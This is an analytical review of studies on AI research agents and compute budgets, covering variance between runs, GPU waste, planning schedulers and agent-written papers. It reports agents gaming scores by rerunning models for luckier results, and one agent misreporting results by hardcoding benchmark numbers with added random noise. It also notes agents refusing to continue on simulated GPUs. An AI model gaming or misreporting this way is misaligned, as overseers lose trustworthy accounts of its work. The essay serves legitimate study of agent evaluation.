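The nine agents in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) shared findings and code, so their progress curves can't be treated as nine repeated runs. One agent's discovery could improve all the others' results. Each agent also began with a different, rather vague research direction. A second team without assigned directions soon concentrated on a few similar ideas and made much less progress, though it still reached almost three times the human score. There was only one team in each condition, so the difference could partly be luck.

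The agents could submit as many solutions for scoring as they liked. Some trained with many random seeds and kept the best result, so selection on noise may have inflated their scores. Tests on new data are therefore more informative. In those tests, the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second method recovered 0.75 on mathematics and lowered performance on coding.

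Wen and colleagues then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, well below the top. They suspect they adapted it poorly. The agents had made steady progress over 800 hours on two small models, but the method didn't clearly help on a large one. More hours on the small models might have raised the score further without producing a method that worked better on the large one.

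In a larger study that followed in August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of five agents reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, such as deception and flattery. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one H200, and a team worked for up to 48 hours. In all ten cases, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. This is easier than beating a strong published method, but the consistency is striking compared with ResearchGym's one success in 15.

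Chen and colleagues repeated some conditions often enough to estimate the noise. They compared 30 runs that began with an idea from an experienced human researcher with 30 that chose their own direction, and found similar results. With 30 runs on each side, they would usually have detected a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation. On one task, they also ran three types of team seven times each: teams with no human idea, teams with one shared idea, and teams with five different ideas. The teams with five ideas explored more widely at first, but this advantage disappeared within about 20 methods, and they finished no better than the others.

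Single runs in the same study would have been misleading. On one task, a team with full internet access closed 23.3% of the gap to perfect behaviour, while a team with no internet access but a literature review prepared in advance closed 29.4%. Removing internet access probably didn't improve the result. Chen and colleagues warn that results varied more between repeated runs of the same condition than between conditions.

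Two teams of 12 agents also worked for a week each, with eight H100s per agent, or about 16,000 GPU-hours per team. This is more than five times the budget of an InnovationEval run. Both teams tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour at once. The first team scored 17.1 after one day, 18.3 after three and 21.6 on the last day. The second scored 20.2 after one day and 38.7 after three, then made 112 more submissions without improving its score.

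Those 112 submissions were about half of the second team's total, and blind search would also produce a plateau that long about half the time. The evaluators' checks also contributed to the plateau. Twelve submissions beat the winning score, but the checks rejected all of them, in each case partly because the model had started refusing harmless requests. More compute would have helped only if it had led the agents to a different kind of solution.

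Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in only 39 of the 1,601 methods in the main experiments. In 26 of those, the agent reran the same model in the hope of a luckier score, much like the reruns in InnovationEval. One agent described this as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three for its task.

In a final experiment relevant to the weak transfer to Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 5 worked directly on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 instead of a small stand-in. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions and reached an alignment score of 65%, close to the released model's 72%. This is one run, and the agent was optimizing for the same kind of audit that produced the score. Still, it suggests that some of the extra compute should go into experiments at the scale of the target model.

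### Which tasks give steady results

Dividing the standard deviation between runs by the average gain or score roughly compares how much runs vary on these tasks. The ratio is 3% on Mars-Bench, about 20% for a strong model's first day on the speedrun, 41% on PFDelta and more than 100% on some ResearchGym tasks.

Part of the pattern may be simple arithmetic. Suppose a task offers $k$ independent improvements of equal size, and an agent finds each with probability $p$. The spread relative to the average gain is

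$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{kp}}$$

If there is one improvement to find and an agent has a 50% chance of finding it, the standard deviation of the gain across runs is 100% of the average gain. With 20 independent improvements of equal size, it falls to 22%, because lucky and unlucky outcomes largely cancel within each run. The effect of extra time is also more predictable when there are many improvements to find, since an agent that has found ten can go on to the next. The speedrun and the small-model training task in *AutoScientists* both seem to be tasks of this kind. In the *AutoScientists* task, three teams of agents followed different routes and ended at losses of 0.9777, 0.9795 and 0.9780. The team with the worst result stopped before trying a change that had helped the best one.

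Results can also vary little because a task is too hard for the agent. Cai and colleagues tested this with logic puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust, running three language models 8 to 32 times at most puzzle sizes. Results hardly varied when the puzzles were very easy or far too hard, and varied most when a model did about half as well as a strong conventional solver. This pattern is partly unavoidable, because scores near the top or bottom of a scale have little room to vary. Evaluators therefore shouldn't take close agreement between several poor runs as a sign that they have measured the agent's potential well. A slightly better model, or an easier version of the task, might produce results that vary widely between runs.

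The size of the variation also affects how to spend a larger budget. On 13 long programming and research tasks, Cai and colleagues compared one long run with the best of four runs a quarter as long, measuring the budget in the language model's tokens rather than GPU time. The four short runs did better on nine tasks, often by very little. On a task about tracing groundwater pollution, where long runs had a standard deviation of 18 points, the best of four short runs averaged 76 and a single long run 65. On a code-breaking task, where the standard deviation was only 2.4, the long run scored 155 and the best of the short runs 141. Evaluators may therefore get more from several fresh starts when attempts at a task differ widely, and more from longer runs when every attempt makes similar, steady progress.

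## Whether agents make good use of the GPUs they have

An agent that wastes half its GPU time could gain as much by stopping the waste as by getting twice as many GPUs. If it wasted the new GPUs too, a bigger budget would change very little. MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions for agents, tested agents with an additional GPU and found no attempt to use it in the logs inspected. ComputeWise, by Pakhomov and colleagues, cites this example and measures how much GPU time agents spend on work that their answers require.

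### Busy GPUs and useful GPUs

In one ComputeWise task, an agent has four GPUs and must decide which of nine optimizers to adopt. An optimizer passes if it takes at most 25% longer to train than the baseline and its loss after 1,000 steps is at least 0.005 lower. The agent can launch fifty training jobs, five for the baseline and five for each candidate.

Half an hour of training is enough to show that eight of the nine candidates can't pass. A careful engineer would stop those eight at that point, finish the ten jobs that still matter, and have the answer after 4.0 hours. Claude Opus 5.5 ran all fifty jobs to the end. It chose correctly but took 19.0 hours, and the GPUs were busy for 93% of that time.

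Better scheduling alone would have saved little of that. The fifty jobs take 70.6 GPU-hours, so running them all on four GPUs takes at least 17.7 hours, even with no idle time. More GPUs would have helped, but very inefficiently. Running every job takes at least 8.8 hours on eight GPUs and 4.4 on sixteen, so an agent that stopped hopeless jobs early would finish sooner on four GPUs than one that ran everything on sixteen.

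The comparison is slightly biased against Opus, because Pakhomov and colleagues wrote the 4.0-hour schedule knowing which candidate would pass. They estimate that this exaggerates the agents' delay by about 9%. All fifty results might also be useful for some other purpose, although the task didn't require them.

### Where the GPU time went

Hundreds of experiments like this would be very expensive on real hardware, so Pakhomov and colleagues built a simulated GPU. The agent's script starts normally, but when it reaches the training, the simulator waits as long as the original job took and then returns the numbers recorded from that job. The recordings fix the right answer in advance, so agents that answer correctly differ only in how long they take. In three runs, the agent worked out that the GPUs were simulated and refused to go on. A check of 194 jobs on real GPUs mostly agreed with the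 recordings, but no agent has done these tasks on real GPUs.

Eight models worked on nine tasks without help. Across 148 runs, they spent 52% of the GPU time they held on work the answer needed and 22% on work it didn't need, and left the other 26% idle. The split varied greatly between tasks, as these six show.

| Task | Needed | Unneeded | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose among nine optimizers | 22% | 69% | 9% |
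| Find the best of three optimizers, with a statistical test | 42% | 40% | 17% |
| Find which memory-saving methods keep a model accurate | 23% | 38% | 39% |
| Choose among seven ways to filter training data | 70% | 0% | 30% |
| Fill in a table from 40 evaluations | 71% | 1% | 28% |
| Fill in a table from 38 evaluations, on eight GPUs | 53% | 1% | 46% |

Raising the share of GPU time an agent spends on needed work from 52% to 100% would be equivalent to having about 1.9 times as many GPUs. No agent could quite reach 100%, because some idle time is unavoidable. The median correct run took 1.44 times as long as the careful schedule, and about a quarter of correct runs took at least twice as long.

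In the 40-evaluation task, every job is necessary, but agents lost time by running the jobs in a bad order. One evaluation takes 8.1 hours, and the instructions list it 36th. If the agent starts it first, four GPUs finish everything in about 9.1 hours. In tasks of this kind, agents typically started the long evaluation after 3.4 hours, so they couldn't finish before hour 11.5, and most of the GPUs were idle at the end. Adding GPUs is a poor remedy because the task would still take at least 8.1 hours. Doubling them would save at most an hour for an agent that starts the long evaluation first.

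Waste also varies between runs of the same model. Three Opus 5.5 runs on the data-filtering task trained the same 16 models and all answered correctly, but the fastest took 6.9 GPU-hours and the slowest took 14.7. The slowest left all four GPUs idle for two hours between batches. With a limit of 7 GPU-hours, the fastest would have succeeded and the slowest would have run out of time. Evaluators who saw only the slowest run might have concluded that the task needs a bigger budget.

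### Why reminders and schedulers failed

Idle GPUs are easy to prevent when the work is a simple list of jobs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 divided fourteen jobs among four GPUs in advance, and three GPUs ran out of work while jobs were still waiting for the fourth. The whole list took 1.45 times as long as it would have under the best schedule. Adding one sentence to the instructions, saying that no GPU should sit idle while work remained, reduced this to 1.02 times.

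The same one-sentence reminder made little difference on the nine research tasks, and so did a scheduler that starts waiting jobs whenever a GPU is free. Pakhomov and colleagues tried both with two Claude models. For only 6% of the time, a GPU was idle while a job was ready to start, and the reminder cut this to 0.5%. But GPUs were idle another 22% of the time with nothing left to launch, usually because a long job had started late, and neither fix made much difference to this. The share of unneeded work rose from 21% to 26% with the reminder and to 25% with the scheduler.

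The optimizer task accounts for most of that rise. Without either fix, three of its six runs launched fewer than the fifty jobs available. With either fix, all twelve runs launched 49 or 50. An agent that has to keep every GPU busy can do so by running jobs it doesn't need, and extra GPUs might also lead to unneeded jobs. ResearchGym's tool for parallel jobs also added capacity that its agent couldn't manage, and the agent's results got worse.

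### Planning before launching

Pakhomov and colleagues got much better results by making the agent plan first. Before any job starts, the agent writes down its decision rule, the jobs the rule could require, a guess at how long each will take, and the result that could eliminate each candidate with the least compute. An ordinary program then starts and stops the jobs, and calls the agent only when a result needs judging.

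In one run, Sonnet 5.5 had to find which memory-saving methods score within 2 points of an unmodified language model on every test. After thirty minutes, the program reported that one method had scored 59.96 against the unmodified model's 62.42. The agent rejected the method seven seconds later, and the program stopped one of the method's evaluations and cancelled two more, including one that takes 8.1 hours. The run finished in 4.5 hours, compared with 9.7 hours when Sonnet worked without help.

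To measure the method's overall effect, Pakhomov and colleagues added up the excess time for each model on each task, so a median of 1.4 times the careful schedule counts as 0.4. Across five models, the total fell 82%, from 31.3 to 5.6. It fell by about 90% for the three Claude models, 63% for GPT-6 Astra and 48% for GPT-6.1 Sol. These figures probably overstate the improvement somewhat, because the team tuned the method on the same nine tasks.

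Most of the remaining delay came from bad plans. On the task with the statistical test, half of the 49 training jobs can provide enough evidence, but the program stops early only if the plan specifies when to check. Opus included such a check in 15 of 16 plans, and the smaller Haiku 5.5 included it in none. Deciding how much evidence is enough is part of research, and a scheduler can't do it for the agent. On the eight-GPU table, every plan underestimated how long the longest evaluation would take.

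The agents in ComputeWise also choose from a list of existing jobs. Nobody has tested whether the method works when agents have to invent experiments as they go, as they do in most of the tests where people ask about compute. Because the right answer is fixed, saving GPU time only helps the agent reach it sooner. In an open-ended search, the agent would have to find a worthwhile use for the time it saved.

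### How common is this waste?

ComputeWise can't show how well agents use GPUs on research tasks in general, because Pakhomov and colleagues chose tasks on which agents waste time. They started with 28 realistic designs, each meant to provoke one kind of waste. They dropped twelve because agents wasted too little on them, four because agents couldn't reach properly supported answers, two because the reminder fixed the problem, and one because it duplicated another task. The 52% therefore describes tasks on which agents still wasted time after the simple fixes. On a random selection of research tasks, the useful share could easily be much higher.

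People waste GPU time too. Pakhomov and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Jeon and colleagues of a company's GPU cluster, in which successful jobs used an average of 62% of their GPU time after their training loss had come within 0.1% of its lowest value. Part of that may have been reasonable caution, since nobody can be sure a job has stopped improving without running it longer.

### Athanor: GPUs that rarely waited

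In the Athanor campaign, which also used Opus 5.5, GPUs sat idle waiting for an agent for less than 1% of GPU-hours. Jobs held the GPUs for 93% of the available time, the same percentage as in the wasteful optimizer run. The tools and the task probably explain more of the difference from ComputeWise, where GPUs sat idle, than the model does. In Athanor, an agent starts a job with one command and can then start others, and the system wakes it as soon as any result arrives.

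According to the GPUs' own measurements, they were computing for about 75% of the 3,315 available GPU-hours. Reinforcement learning left GPUs almost idle for 155 GPU-hours because each training step has to wait for the longest answer in its batch. Jobs spent about another 90 GPU-hours starting up. Together, these account for about 7% of the available GPU-hours. Recovering that time could be worthwhile, but it would add far less compute than doubling the budget.

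It is harder to tell how much of the computing was useful. Zhou and colleagues count only 22 of the 174 models that the agents fully evaluated as ancestors of the team's submission. The others weren't necessarily a waste, since the agents couldn't know beforehand which models would turn out well, and a failed experiment can steer the next one. ComputeWise can separate needed from unneeded work only because each task states a rule for the decision.

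At least one Athanor agent did what Opus failed to do in the optimizer task. The model it was training kept getting stuck repeating itself when it always chose the most likely next word, as most of the tests required. The agent began reinforcement learning to fix this, checked the results after 25 steps, and stopped the job because the repetition hadn't improved. The training used randomly sampled answers, which rarely get stuck, so the agent changed a quarter of them to answers that always used the most likely next word and restarted with a new set of problems. The model's score rose from 49.7 to 57.3, and the other three agents copied the change within hours.

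The agents in Athanor would probably have kept more GPUs busy, but their results might not have improved much. Most of the gain came on the first day, and during the last two days no step that led to the submission added new training data. The agents were mostly merging and retraining closely related models, and they might have used extra GPUs to do more of that.

### ResearchArena: the same agent on bigger hardware

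*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that compute is not the bottleneck at all. In its test, ResearchArena, three agents wrote 117 computer-science papers, and none was good enough for a leading conference. The main problem was the experiments, which were often too small, didn't follow the agent's own plan, or were never run. In 77% of its papers, one agent, Kimi Code, reported results or settings that didn't match its own records. In one case, its program contained the benchmark results as fixed numbers and added random variation to them.

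Zhang and colleagues tested this claim by changing the hardware, which most people who make it don't do. They had the agent Codex, running GPT-5.4, write three papers on each of eight topics with one A6000, a workstation GPU, then repeated all 24 runs with eight H100s. Three AI reviewers, who could inspect the code and results, scored each paper from 0 to 10, with 8 needed for acceptance. The average score was 4.51 with the A6000 and 4.26 with the H100s.

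The listed differences for the eight topics range from −1.00 to +0.22. They average −0.20, a slightly smaller drop than the published one, with a 95% interval of −0.56 to +0.17. The test is therefore precise enough to show that a gain of even half a point is unlikely, and the papers needed about three and a half more points to be accepted.

How much extra compute Codex had is less clear. Zhang and colleagues say they matched the budget to the A6000 runs. If they mean the same number of wall-clock hours, Codex had eight times the GPU-hours on much faster chips, and the result is strong evidence that it couldn't make good use of them. If they mean the same number of GPU-hours or the same cost, the test provides little evidence about the effect of a larger budget. They also describe the hardware inconsistently, as either one H100 or eight, and don't report how much of it Codex used.

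Codex may also be the wrong agent for this test, since an agent that plans bigger experiments could have gained more from the larger GPUs. Codex planned an average of 5.7 experiments per paper, compared with 10.6 for Claude Code and 13.2 for Kimi Code, and often presented its work as a small pilot study. About 42% of its papers on these topics had experiments that were too limited. Zhang and colleagues give only the scores, so it is unclear whether that share fell with the larger GPUs. If it did, compute fixed part of the problem even without changing the overall score.

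### Two papers that their reviewers rejected

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from a Princeton-led team, reached a similar conclusion with less direct evidence. The team took the main questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was whether changes to a language model's weights can control its personality. The other was how to detect that a model for tabular data has become less accurate after deployment. The agents had six days, including a one-day extension. An author of each original paper reviewed the agent's paper on the same question, and both reviewers rejected the papers they read.

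The transcripts suggest that the agents mainly lacked judgment. The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five, having tested one of its three methods. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly because of results on small or artificial datasets. It then wrote a paper arguing that looking inside the model offers no advantage. AI reviewers recommended rejecting the paper in all ten rounds of self-review. The agent responded by adding caveats instead of trying a new approach, although it had more than 100 hours left when it gave up on its sixth approach.

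An agent that runs small tests and doesn't return to rejected ideas can lose good ones. If a test has a 30% chance of detecting a real effect, the agent will discard a good idea 70% of the time, and extra GPU-hours later in the run can't help unless the agent returns to that idea.

The two agents each left more than half of their $3,000 token budget unspent, which is partly why Kirgis and colleagues infer that more time or resources would not have changed the main results. But the agents had separate, much smaller budgets for GPUs, and they spent most of them. The personality agent spent $392 of $500, and the other agent spent $69 of $100. At the $2.50 per GPU-hour that Jaffe and Sherburn used for TasteVal, $500 buys 200 GPU-hours and $100 buys 40, compared with 3,000 for each agent in InnovationEval.

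Unspent GPU money doesn't prove that the budget was large enough. An agent with $100 for six days may choose small experiments from the start because it doesn't know what it will need later. With $1,000, it might plan larger ones. The original authors thought the budgets were large enough for these questions, but their own projects had used far more GPU time.

The one-day extension is the closest thing in the study to a test of extra resources. It came after the agents had submitted drafts and listed what they would do with more time. The personality agent used the extra day to test a new method for nine hours on three GPUs, and the method failed. The other agent still rejected its own paper in its final self-review. This is some evidence against simply extending the runs, but both agents had already been committed to their approaches for days, so a larger GPU budget at the beginning could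 have had a different effect.

More reasoning seemed to help. Earlier trial runs with the model's reasoning switched off produced weaker literature reviews and much worse writing, but they failed in the same basic ways. Kirgis and colleagues also revised the agents' instructions after those trials, so the improvement may not come entirely from the reasoning.

In a repeat of the tabular-data project, GPT-5.6 Sol used most of its token budget moving between hypotheses before it began to test one at a larger scale. A larger token budget might have let it finish those tests, but more GPUs would not have helped once it ran out of tokens, because it could no longer launch jobs.
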